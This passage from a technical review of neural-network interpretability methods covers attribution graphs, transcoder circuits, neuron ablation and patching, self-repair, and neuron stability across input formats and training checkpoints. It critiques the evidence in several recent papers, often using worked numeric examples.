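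This needs only 36,864 scores, but it can miss the best path. Suppose A in layer 1 and B in layer 2 are backups for each other, so the probability of the right answer falls by 0.8 only if both are removed. Removing two other neurons, C in layer 1 and D in layer 2, lowers the probability by 0.1 and 0.05 independently. In layer 1, A scores 0 by itself, so the search keeps C. In layer 2, adding B to C gains nothing, so the search adds D. Removing the resulting path lowers the probability by 0.15, while removing the path through A and B would lower it by 0.8. Keeping several partial paths at each layer would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

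To test the paths, Wang and colleagues found one for each image, set the neurons in that path to zero and measured the change in classification accuracy. A path has 24 neurons in ViT-L-32 and 12 in the other models.

| Neurons chosen by | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-32 | MAE-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation in each layer | +0.07 points | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Influence Pattern | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
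| Joint attribution score | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |

The joint score found the most influential neurons in every model. Doubling their activations also raised accuracy by 2.04 to 7.28 points. This gain is somewhat expected, because the search uses the correct label to find neurons that raise that label's probability.

The table has no random control. It also doesn't include the neurons with the highest individual scores, so it can't show whether scoring neurons jointly helped.

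Another experiment kept five neurons per layer for each class of image and zeroed all the others. Choosing neurons by the joint score gave 54.1% accuracy, only slightly better than the 53.2% from choosing them by activation. Both figures are inflated because each image's true class determined which neurons were kept.

### Attribution graphs

A neuron path has to include a neuron from every layer, whether or not that layer matters for the prediction. An attribution graph doesn't need a component from every layer. It shows how much each active component contributed to the others and to the output for one prompt.

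The nodes are the input tokens, the model's neurons or features, and a few likely output tokens. A neuron has a separate node at each token position. An edge runs from an earlier node to a later one, and its weight is how much the earlier node contributed to the later node's value.

These parts add up properly only if the model is linear, which it isn't. Researchers therefore run the model once and hold some of the values from that run fixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, fix three kinds of value:

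- the attention pattern, which determines how much each position takes from earlier positions
- the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream
- the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) in Swish, by which a neuron multiplies its gate value g

A gated neuron still multiplies two values that depend on its input. The toy neuron from the first section had g = 2, u = −1.5 and a Swish factor of 0.88, so its activation was 0.88 × 2 × −1.5 = −2.64. Multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives −5.28, twice the activation, because each input counts once through the gate and once through the up branch. Arora and colleagues correct this by halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such branches.

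With these rules, a researcher can trace an output score back to the input. Suppose the colon after a loop header has a score of 4, with 3 from neuron B and 1 from neuron C. B's activation is 2, with 1.5 from neuron A in an earlier layer and 0.5 directly from the token `for`. A's activation is 1, with 0.6 from the preceding newline and 0.4 from `for`. All of C's activation comes from `for`.

| Edge | Share of the receiving neuron's activation | Part of the colon's score it carries |
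|---|---|---|
| A → B | 1.5 / 2 | 2.25 |
| `for` → B | 0.5 / 2 | 0.75 |
| `for` → C | 1 | 1.00 |
| newline → A | 0.6 / 1 | 1.35 |
| `for` → A | 0.4 / 1 | 0.90 |

Each neuron's part of the score is divided among the nodes that activated it. At the input, `for` contributes 0.75 + 1.00 + 0.90 = 2.65 and the newline contributes 1.35, for a total of 4. Real graphs are much larger, so researchers remove the weakest nodes and edges before reading them.

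Holding the attention pattern fixed leaves out part of the explanation. To close a bracket correctly, for example, a model might attend to the last bracket that is still open. The graph would show what information came from that bracket, but not what made the model attend to it instead of the others.

### Transcoder circuits

Researchers first built graphs like these from learned features, because they expected polysemantic neurons to make neuron graphs unreadable. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders, wide networks trained to replace a model's MLP blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder keeps most of its features at zero, but it predicts the MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input.

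Each feature has a reading vector and a writing vector, like a neuron. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is:

contribution = earlier feature's activation × (its writing vector · the later feature's reading vector)

Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the weights, so it describes how strongly the two features are connected on any input. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, keep the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeat the process for each of those.

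They tested whether they could use this to work out what a feature does without reading the text that activates it. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the strongest paths led back to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and its top-activating examples confirmed the guess.

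They also compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model should continue with a later year. They kept the top features or neurons in one MLP block and set the rest to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the block's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. But the transcoder never recovered the original model's full performance, and its 24th feature made the results sharply worse.

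The ranking may have disadvantaged the neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues selected the features and neurons whose activations varied most across the prompts, not those with the largest effect on the answer. Yu and Ananiadou's results suggest that ranking by activation alone can miss the neurons that matter.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features again, using attribution to choose both. Their score, RelP, is activation times gradient, where they calculate the gradient under the fixed-value rules for attribution graphs. RelP takes one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients takes ten.

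The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model. The prompts came in pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". For each pair, the researchers multiplied the gradient by the difference between a neuron's activations on the two prompts. They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs per template to find the circuit and 40 to test it.

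To measure how well a circuit works, they replace every neuron outside it with its average activation and calculate:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m is the score of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, and m_none is the value of m when all neurons are set to their average activations. If m is 5 for the intact model and 4.2 for the circuit alone, and m_none is 1, faithfulness is (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.8. A reverse test sets only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should bring the result close to zero.

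About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron twice if it matters at two token positions. Attention isn't part of these circuits, so it still operates normally when the neurons outside the circuit are replaced.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features to work equally well, but with RelP the difference disappeared. The choice of what to count as a neuron mattered even more. Circuits built from the MLP block's outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from the activations before the down-projection. Two Gemma 2 models showed similar patterns.

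This weakens one argument for transcoders and autoencoders, which is that neurons are too numerous to form small circuits. But a small circuit can still be hard to understand. One of the most influential neurons for subject-verb agreement is strongly negative on plural subjects in English and positive on some Spanish and Portuguese verb forms. The automatic description of its negative activations mentions "direct references to objects or concepts", which gives little idea of its role in agreement.

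The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges, too many to read as separate paths, to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8.

They made a smaller graph for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It had 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They had already excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit regardless of the task. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

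Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. These interventions are good evidence for the groups' roles, but the six-part diagram represents only 9% of the neurons in the graph.

### Predicting whether generated code is correct

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to predict, without running a generated program, whether each of its lines is correct. They adapted the method from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, which looks for errors in a model's written reasoning. They studied Gemma-2-2B-it, a small general-purpose model. The graph's nodes are transcoder features rather than neurons, plus error nodes for the part of each MLP block's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

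The programs were solutions to short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, along with Java and C++ versions of the same problems. He and colleagues built a graph for each line and reduced it to a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how densely the nodes were connected and how much influence came from error nodes. They then trained a classifier on these numbers. GPT-4o judged each line, and its judgments served as the correct answers for training and testing.

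They report AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, rather than accuracy.

| Test language | Lines | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,447 | 0.80 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.51 |
| Java | 3,126 | 0.68 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.58 |
| C++ | 3,423 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.59 |

The classifier clearly beat the eight baselines when it was trained and tested on the same language. It would still be a poor error detector, because a setting that catches 95% of incorrect Python lines also flags 78% of the correct ones. Its advantage mostly disappeared when the training and test languages differed, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the signals are robust across languages.

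The baselines are all formulas based on the model's confidence or on how its internal vectors change. None is a classifier trained on the same labels as the method, so the comparison makes the method look stronger than the evidence supports. A probe trained on the model's activations with those labels would be a fairer comparison.

The labels may also let a classifier do better than chance by estimating how far down the program a line is. GPT-4o was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as incorrect, so later lines are more likely to have that label. The number of active features probably also rises as the program gets longer, which would help the classifier estimate a line's position. This might explain why AUROC rose from about 0.80 to 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, though He and colleagues attribute the rise to richer activations in longer programs.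 A baseline that used only the line number would test this.

The paper also describes an intervention on a faulty binary search. The model had written `high = mid`, which can cause an infinite loop. Setting one transcoder feature to zero made the model write `high = mid - 1` instead. This shows that the feature affected the line, but the paper doesn't report how often such repairs work or break correct code.

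*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) traced how Gemma-2-2b, a model from the same family, classified 472 C and C++ samples as vulnerable or safe. It reports that the model relied mainly on attention heads that recognise safe coding patterns, not on signs of a vulnerability. If so, a graph that takes the attention pattern as given could miss an important part of how the model classifies code.

None of these studies traces paths of individual MLP neurons through a model trained on code. Arora and colleagues trace neurons without testing code, and He and colleagues study code by tracing transcoder features in a general-purpose model. Arora and colleagues' method should also work on code models with gated MLP blocks, such as OpenCoder. Pairs of prompts like `print(x` and `data[x`, which need different closing brackets, could replace the pairs with singular and plural subjects.

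### Circuits that change with the prompts

A graph describes one prompt, so researchers usually average over many prompts to find a circuit for a task. The result can depend heavily on which prompts they choose. Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that one common method produced markedly different circuits when they paraphrased the prompts, according to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

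This could mean that the method's estimates are noisy, or that the model really processes the prompts differently. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second explanation. It reports that circuits differ between prompts even within one task, so an average can hide several mechanisms. In code, a model might use different neurons to predict the colon after `for x in xs` and after `for i in range(9)`, and a circuit averaged over both might not describe either prediction well.

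Anani and colleagues deal with the instability by keeping only the components that survive changes to the set of prompts:

1. Delete each prompt with probability p, and search for a circuit using the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this many times and record how often the search selects each component.
3. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if the search leaves it out in more than τ, and otherwise make no decision.

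They prove that, with high confidence, the decisions in step 3 stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, this gives log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, so the guarantee covers four changes. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

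But the guarantee is too narrow to cover paraphrasing. With 300 prompts, four changes affect just over 1% of the set, while rewording every prompt counts as 300 changes. To cover that many, p would have to be at least 99.8%, leaving less than one prompt per run on average. A certified circuit can also be consistently wrong. If every loop in the prompts has the same indentation, a neuron that responds only to the indentation could be certified as part of the circuit for loops.

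## Testing an attribution by removing or replacing neurons

Two neurons can have the same activation on every input even if later layers use only one of them. To find out which, researchers have to change one neuron's activation while leaving the rest of the model alone, and see whether the prediction changes.

Researchers ablate an activation by replacing it to destroy the information it carries, whereas in activation patching they replace it with the activation from a second input, chosen to differ from the first in one respect.

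### Four kinds of ablation

Ablating a neuron means choosing a value to put in place of its activation:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of texts.
- Resampling uses the neuron's activation on some other, randomly chosen input.
- Peak ablation uses the neuron's most common activation. Researchers sort its activations into narrow bins and take the middle of the fullest one.

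The choice of replacement value matters most for neurons whose usual activation is far from zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on loop headers, which make up 20% of positions, and 2 everywhere else. Its mean activation is 2.8, and its most common activation is 2.

| Method | New activation | Change on a loop header | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | −2 |
| Mean | 2.8 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
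| Resampling | 2 or 6 | −4 or 0 | 0 or +4 |
| Peak | 2 | −4 | 0 |

Zero, mean and peak ablation all destroy the same information, because each makes the neuron's activation the same at loop headers as everywhere else. Zero ablation also removes a contribution that later layers have always received, even at positions without a loop. Peak ablation leaves the positions without a loop unchanged. Resampling uses only activations that occur in practice, but it sometimes places a loop header's activation where there is no loop.

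*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed peak ablation and compared it with the other three methods. It tested two models that predict the next token (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), one that fills in missing words (RoBERTa Large) and a vision transformer that classifies images (ViT). The neurons it ablated were the values just before the output matrix of each attention module, not MLP neurons. The table shows accuracy after ablating a random half of these attention neurons.

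| Method | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampling | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% | 39.3% |

In Mistral, zero ablation lowered accuracy by 12.0 percentage points and peak ablation by 8.8. Both destroy the same information, so at least a quarter of the damage from zero ablation came from the unusual activations it created. In ViT, the differences between zero, mean and peak ablation were not statistically significant. When the researchers ablated 90% of the neurons, zero ablation gave the highest accuracy in both RoBERTa and ViT, so no method was best in every case.

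Resampling did badly partly because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Activations from other ordinary programs would probably do less harm. The results for zero ablation may be too favourable for MLP neurons, because most of the attention neurons had activations centred on zero.

### Activation patching between two inputs

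Patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as `print(x` and `data[x`. A researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on `data[x` again with one activation copied from `print(x`. If m is the score of `)` minus the score of `]`, the result is:

recovery = (m_patched − m_data) / (m_print − m_data)

For example, if m is 4 for `print(x`, −3 for `data[x` and −1.6 after patching, the recovery is 1.4 / 7 = 0.2, so the neuron accounts for about a fifth of the difference between the two predictions.

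Unlike zero ablation, patching always uses an activation that the neuron has on a real and very similar input. But it can't measure the effect of anything the two inputs share. A neuron that detects an open bracket of any kind would have the same activation on both, so its recovery would be zero even if the model couldn't close brackets without it.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to study code that contradicts its own comments or names. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In the first, the code and the description agree. The second changes the description, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code instead. They asked CodeLlama-7B-Python and three general-purpose models of similar size to predict each function's output.

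The models were right on 73–89% of the functions without a conflict and on 33–64% of those with one. Many of the wrong answers followed the misleading description. The drop is partly due to how the functions were chosen, since a conflict was included only if it misled at least one of the four models. When the models wrote unit tests for the functions, conflicts also lowered the share of correct assertions by 19 to 44 percentage points.

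Abdelsalam and colleagues then patched the residual stream between versions, one token position and one layer at a time. Recovery was highest at the changed token in early layers (median 1.01, around layer 2) and at the last token in late layers (median 1.00, around layers 23 to 26). In between, usually around layers 10 and 11, a few other tokens had a median recovery of 0.52.

The two high values are almost guaranteed. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only at the changed token, so copying its vector turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, the vector at the last token alone determines the answer. The tokens in between are more informative because they show where the model stores the conflicting information before it reaches the last token. Their median of 0.52 is somewhat inflated, since the researchers counted only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3.

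Each patch in the study replaces a whole residual-stream vector (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B) rather than a single neuron, so the results don't identify which components produced the information, as Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge. They do narrow the search, because a follow-up could patch individual MLP neurons at only the few tokens and layers with high recovery.

### Too much damage, or too little

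Removing a neuron can harm a prediction for reasons unrelated to the feature attributed to it. The removal may produce an unusual activation, or the neuron may matter for almost everything the model does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a small set of "keystone neurons" whose removal makes a language model collapse completely. Removing the same number of random neurons from any one type of weight matrix caused limited damage, and removing neurons with unusually large weights didn't reproduce the collapse. If a set of supposed `for` neurons included a keystone neuron, removing the set would disrupt loops along with everything else.

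Removal can also do less damage than expected because other components seem to make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers remove the attention heads that supply "Mary", other heads partly take over.

A backup like this is hard to find in advance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that testing components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. It instead removes the main components, then measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining one has grown. On the sentences with two names, this method found the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented.

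### Self-repair or a standing counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for a removed one were already counteracting it in the intact model. Apparent self-repair, on this account, is the end of that counteraction rather than a reaction to the removal.

One study examined how four general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and the researchers kept the 478 to 598 pairs per model that the model classified correctly. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that account for much of the classification. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 53–57%.

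Ahmad and colleagues put every possible replacement for a core neuron's activation on one scale, which they call the dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement activation, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its activation on the partner.

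Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −4 | +4 |

Zero is far below the neuron's usual activation for "false", so zero ablation makes both statements look more false instead of removing the signal. It reverses and exaggerates the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. An average over both statements could hide this because the average dose over the pair is 0.

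Mean ablation has a similar problem when a pair's two activations are close together and their midpoint differs from the overall mean. In the researchers' data, it produced doses with magnitudes of up to 5.1.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other units contributed to the verdict at each dose. These units included MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. For doses between −1 and +1, they found that a straight line described the contribution well:

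E(λ) = own + γ × λ

For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, +1 at a dose of 0 and +4 at a dose of −1. The straight line through these values suggests that the unit responds to the core neuron in the same way at every dose, but a researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see a unit that starts to help once the core neuron fails. The paper calls a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

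Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on only after a large loss would have produced a bend rather than a straight line.

The case against self-repair is less complete than the paper's claim of a single explanation suggests. The researchers studied one task and chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may be very different elsewhere. They also concede that their findings don't rule out that a unit with almost no effect in the intact model could become active after a removal.

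*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both mechanisms. It tested Pythia-410M by removing ten attention heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time. Other heads' standing suppression faded almost completely, and backup heads contributed more.

A small ablation effect can mean different things depending on whether a backup or a counterweight is involved. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the colon's score directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 2. If a backup switched on and supplied the other 3, the neuron contributed 5 in the intact model, and ablation underestimates it. If the neuron was also driving a counterweight that subtracted 3, its net effect was 2, as ablation measured. One ablation can't distinguish these cases, but repeating it at several doses might. The effect could also be small because the replacement was close to the neuron's original activation. Ahmad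 and colleagues did not test code, so it is unknown how common counterweights are among neurons that respond to code constructs.

### Twenty neurons in a vulnerability detector

*Dissecting the Black Box* uses ablation to support its account of how Gemma-2-2b classifies C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. For each MLP neuron in four layers, the researchers subtracted its mean activation on safe functions from its mean activation on vulnerable ones. They set the 20 highest-scoring neurons in layer 7 to zero and tested the model on functions it had classified correctly. They also replaced the activations of whole layers with their averages and removed an attention head.

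| Removed | Vulnerable functions still detected | Safe functions still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |

The result does not prove the paper's conclusion that the 20 neurons carry the vulnerability signal, because removing them might only have made the model more likely to answer "safe" for any function. Suppose the model answers "vulnerable" whenever a score is above zero, four vulnerable functions score 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 2, and four safe ones score between −3 and −1. Lowering every score by 1 would cut detection of vulnerable functions from 100% to 50% and leave recognition of safe functions at 100%. Every vulnerable function would still score higher than every safe one, so the scores would separate the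 two groups as well as before.

The choice of test functions makes such a tilt towards "safe" look like a specific loss. The intact model classified all the safe functions correctly, so the tilt could not raise its score on them above 100%. The printed percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these were all the functions that the model got right out of 236 of each kind, the intact model detected only 35% of vulnerable functions and answered "safe" about 80% of the time.

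A tilt toward one answer also explains the other ablations better than the paper's account does. The paper describes head 2 in layer 0 as a safety detector and argues that the model answers "vulnerable" when such heads detect nothing. If so, removing the head should make the model label safe functions vulnerable. But the model still recognised 95.1% of them, and it missed more vulnerable ones. The paper is also inconsistent about the model's default answer, giving it as "vulnerable" in one place and as neutral or safe in another.

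A uniform shift towards "safe" doesn't fully explain the results, however. Without the 20 neurons, the model's prediction for about 13 safe functions changed to "vulnerable", which such a shift would not cause. Without layer 11, the model called 35% of the safe functions vulnerable but only 6% of the vulnerable ones, which neither account predicts.

The paper reports no random controls, so it is unclear whether 20 other neurons from layer 7 would have had a similar effect. It also doesn't describe testing the selected neurons on a separate set of functions. The 20 neurons may simply respond to function length. The paper reports 25,000 to 220,000 active values per layer for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Counts that large must add up values over many tokens, so the vulnerable functions may have been longer.

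To test whether the ablation only shifts the model toward one answer, the researchers could compare the AUROC of its scores for all 472 functions before and after the ablation. The AUROC should stay about the same if so, but fall if the neurons carry information about vulnerabilities.

### What a convincing test needs

About 20 random sets are enough to test one group of neurons, but a study of many constructs needs more. If ablating the selected neurons does more harm than ablating any of the N random sets, the p-value is 1/(N + 1). A standard correction for testing 16 constructs lowers the strictest threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/16, so the study needs at least 319 random sets. Wilam uses 320 when ablating carrier sets for 16 constructs.

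The random sets should also have the same number of units in each layer as the selected set. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this for attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four words. Huang chose the five most influential heads using 100 examples and tested them on another 100. On the test examples, removing one of these heads lowered the right word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats. The average for 1,000 random sets from the same layers was 0.051, and none of them reached 0.412. These are averages over single-head removals, so they don't show what would happen if all five heads were removed together.

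*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of models that judge cognitive impairment from speech, also used comparison sets with similar activity to the selected neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* matched the size of the change, shifting random neurons from the same layers by as many standard deviations as the selected language neurons. Shifting the random neurons caused about 1% as much damage as shifting the selected ones, and it affected all languages equally.

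A test should also measure the effect on other constructs. Huang's heads seemed to matter more for copying words than for arithmetic, but this could have been due to chance (p = 0.078), and the difference shrank in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). GPT-2 solved none of the arithmetic problems even when intact, so accuracy couldn't fall, and only log-probability could show an effect.

The cleanest comparison is between two predictions on the same input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tested a Sudoku-solving model this way on 1,000 new boards where two cells each had only one possible digit. Ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the score of its correct digit by 11.4 and changed the other cell's score by only 0.66. For code, one could remove the supposed `for` neurons, run the model on programs that contain both a `for` header and an `if` header, and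 compare the loss on the two headers' colons.

Researchers should repeat the ablation with several replacement values, including each neuron's mean and peak activation. If a set of neurons seems to matter only when its activations are set to zero, and zero is far from their usual level, the damage probably comes from the unusual activations. Intermediate values can show whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly.

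An MLP neuron's activation also has to be replaced just before the down-projection, which combines the neurons' contributions. Huang found existing code that intervened too late on attention heads, zeroing part of an attention module's output after the module had mixed its heads together. The resulting effects were almost unrelated to those of removing single heads (a correlation of 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

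Researchers should choose neurons on one set of prompts and test them on another. For code, the two sets should use different templates, not just different variable names.

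## Whether a reading holds for other formats and later checkpoints

Testing neurons on new templates shows whether an attribution holds for similar prompts in the same checkpoint. But readers who see a label such as "`for`-loop neuron" may also expect the neuron to do the same job when the input looks very different, or to exist in earlier and later checkpoints.

### One sum in three formats

Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to arithmetic rules using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons do the same job when the calculation appears in a word problem or Python code. They used three general-purpose models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models' accuracy varied widely with format. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 96.9% of multiplications written as code, 75.4%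 of those written as symbols and 65.3% of those written as word problems.

For each format and each of the four operators, they collected 200 prompts that the model answered correctly. They used half of these to find the important neurons at the last token, in the upper layers:

1. Estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying a gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on two different sums. Keep the top 2,000 neurons in each layer.
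2. Measure the effect of these 2,000 exactly, by activation patching, and rank them again.
3. Take the top k neurons per layer for each format, and keep those that are on all three lists.

The overlap between the lists, relative to their combined size, was greatest at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the lists grew. Naganna and colleagues infer that the model uses a small core of neurons for every format, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one. But lower-ranked neurons also have smaller effects, so their ranks depend more on which 100 prompts the researchers used. Comparing the lists from two sets of prompts in the same format would show how much of the decline is noise.

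In Llama-3-8B, between 733 and 803 neurons per operator were on all three lists. If the lists had 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, that is about a quarter of each list. Random lists of that size would share fewer than one neuron. Removing the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues then took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97% of the wrong answers to symbolic prompts, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit, not from different circuits.

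The repair is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks from the numbers, because many of the shared neurons promote the result directly. Copying their activations therefore also copies the answer that the model had already found in the other format. The repair shows that these neurons carry the answer in both formats, but the original mistake could still come from attention or earlier layers, which may process each format differently.

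### Shared neurons with different labels

A neuron can be important in all three formats without matching the same rules in each. Naganna and colleagues therefore ran the rule-matching algorithm separately on each format and grouped the matches into families, such as "the result lies in a certain range". The table shows how many neurons in Llama-3-8B matched the same families in all three formats.

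| Operator | Shared neurons | Same families in all three formats | Same, with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 768 | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The average was 30.6%, compared with about 23% and 17% in the two smaller models. These rates are far above chance, but most shared neurons still gained or lost at least one family when the format changed.

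The exact match is a strict test because a neuron can belong to several families. For example, a neuron might match a range rule and a remainder rule on symbols, but match those two and a digit-pattern rule on code. It fails the exact match, although two of its three families are the same. A neuron can also lose a family when its score falls from 0.61 to 0.59, because the threshold is 0.6.

Naganna and colleagues report that a neuron's families in two formats had an average overlap of 0.75. Some families are so common that the overlap would be high even by chance. For multiplication, it was 0.76, compared with 0.57 when the labels were shuffled. The results are stronger evidence that the formats share neurons than that each neuron keeps its function across formats.

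Larger changes of format can change the list of top neurons too. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models that divide each MLP block into many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. They ranked neurons by the size of their contributions to the residual stream. Two samples shared 61% of their top neurons when both were open-ended text, 67% when both were multiple-choice questions, and 35% when their formats differed.

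This comparison includes the same-format baseline that the arithmetic study lacks, so noise can't explain the whole drop. But a large contribution doesn't always have a large effect on the answer, and the code samples came in only one format. Neither study tests whether a neuron that responds to a Python construct keeps that role elsewhere, such as in pseudocode.

### The loss settles early

Following a neuron through training requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training. Wilam used 35 pretraining checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens, and calculated the carrier sets of 169 Python constructs at each one. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, was constant throughout. Before looking at the data, Wilam predicted that most carrier sets would stop changing at some point.

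For 16 of the constructs, the test prompts contain positions where the grammar fixes or narrows down the next token, such as the colon after a loop header. Wilam followed the loss at 24 kinds of these positions. During the first 4% of training (84 billion tokens), the loss fell for 15 kinds, stayed flat for six and rose for three. During the remaining 96%, it stayed flat for 20 and rose for four. Under the strictest of nine definitions of "flat", the loss rose slightly for 14 of the 24, but it had stopped falling either way.

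Sometimes the model had little left to learn. After `for x`, for instance, its loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 nats, and the best possible average was 0.57 nats because the prompts vary at that point. The model was still far from perfect at predicting later uses of a loop's variable, with a loss of about 2.5 nats at the end. A settled loss at the colon therefore doesn't mean the model has finished learning about loops.

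### Current and old carriers

Wilam also zeroed carrier sets and compared the rise in loss with the average rise from zeroing random sets of the same size. The table gives the median over the constructs.

| Carriers removed | Extra loss over random sets, in nats | 95% interval | Constructs that exceeded all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current set at 4.19 billion tokens | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 2 of 16 |
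| Current set at 84 billion tokens | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 8 of 16 |
| Current set at 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 8 of 16 |
| 84-billion-token set, removed at 2.03 trillion | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.42 | 4 of 14 |

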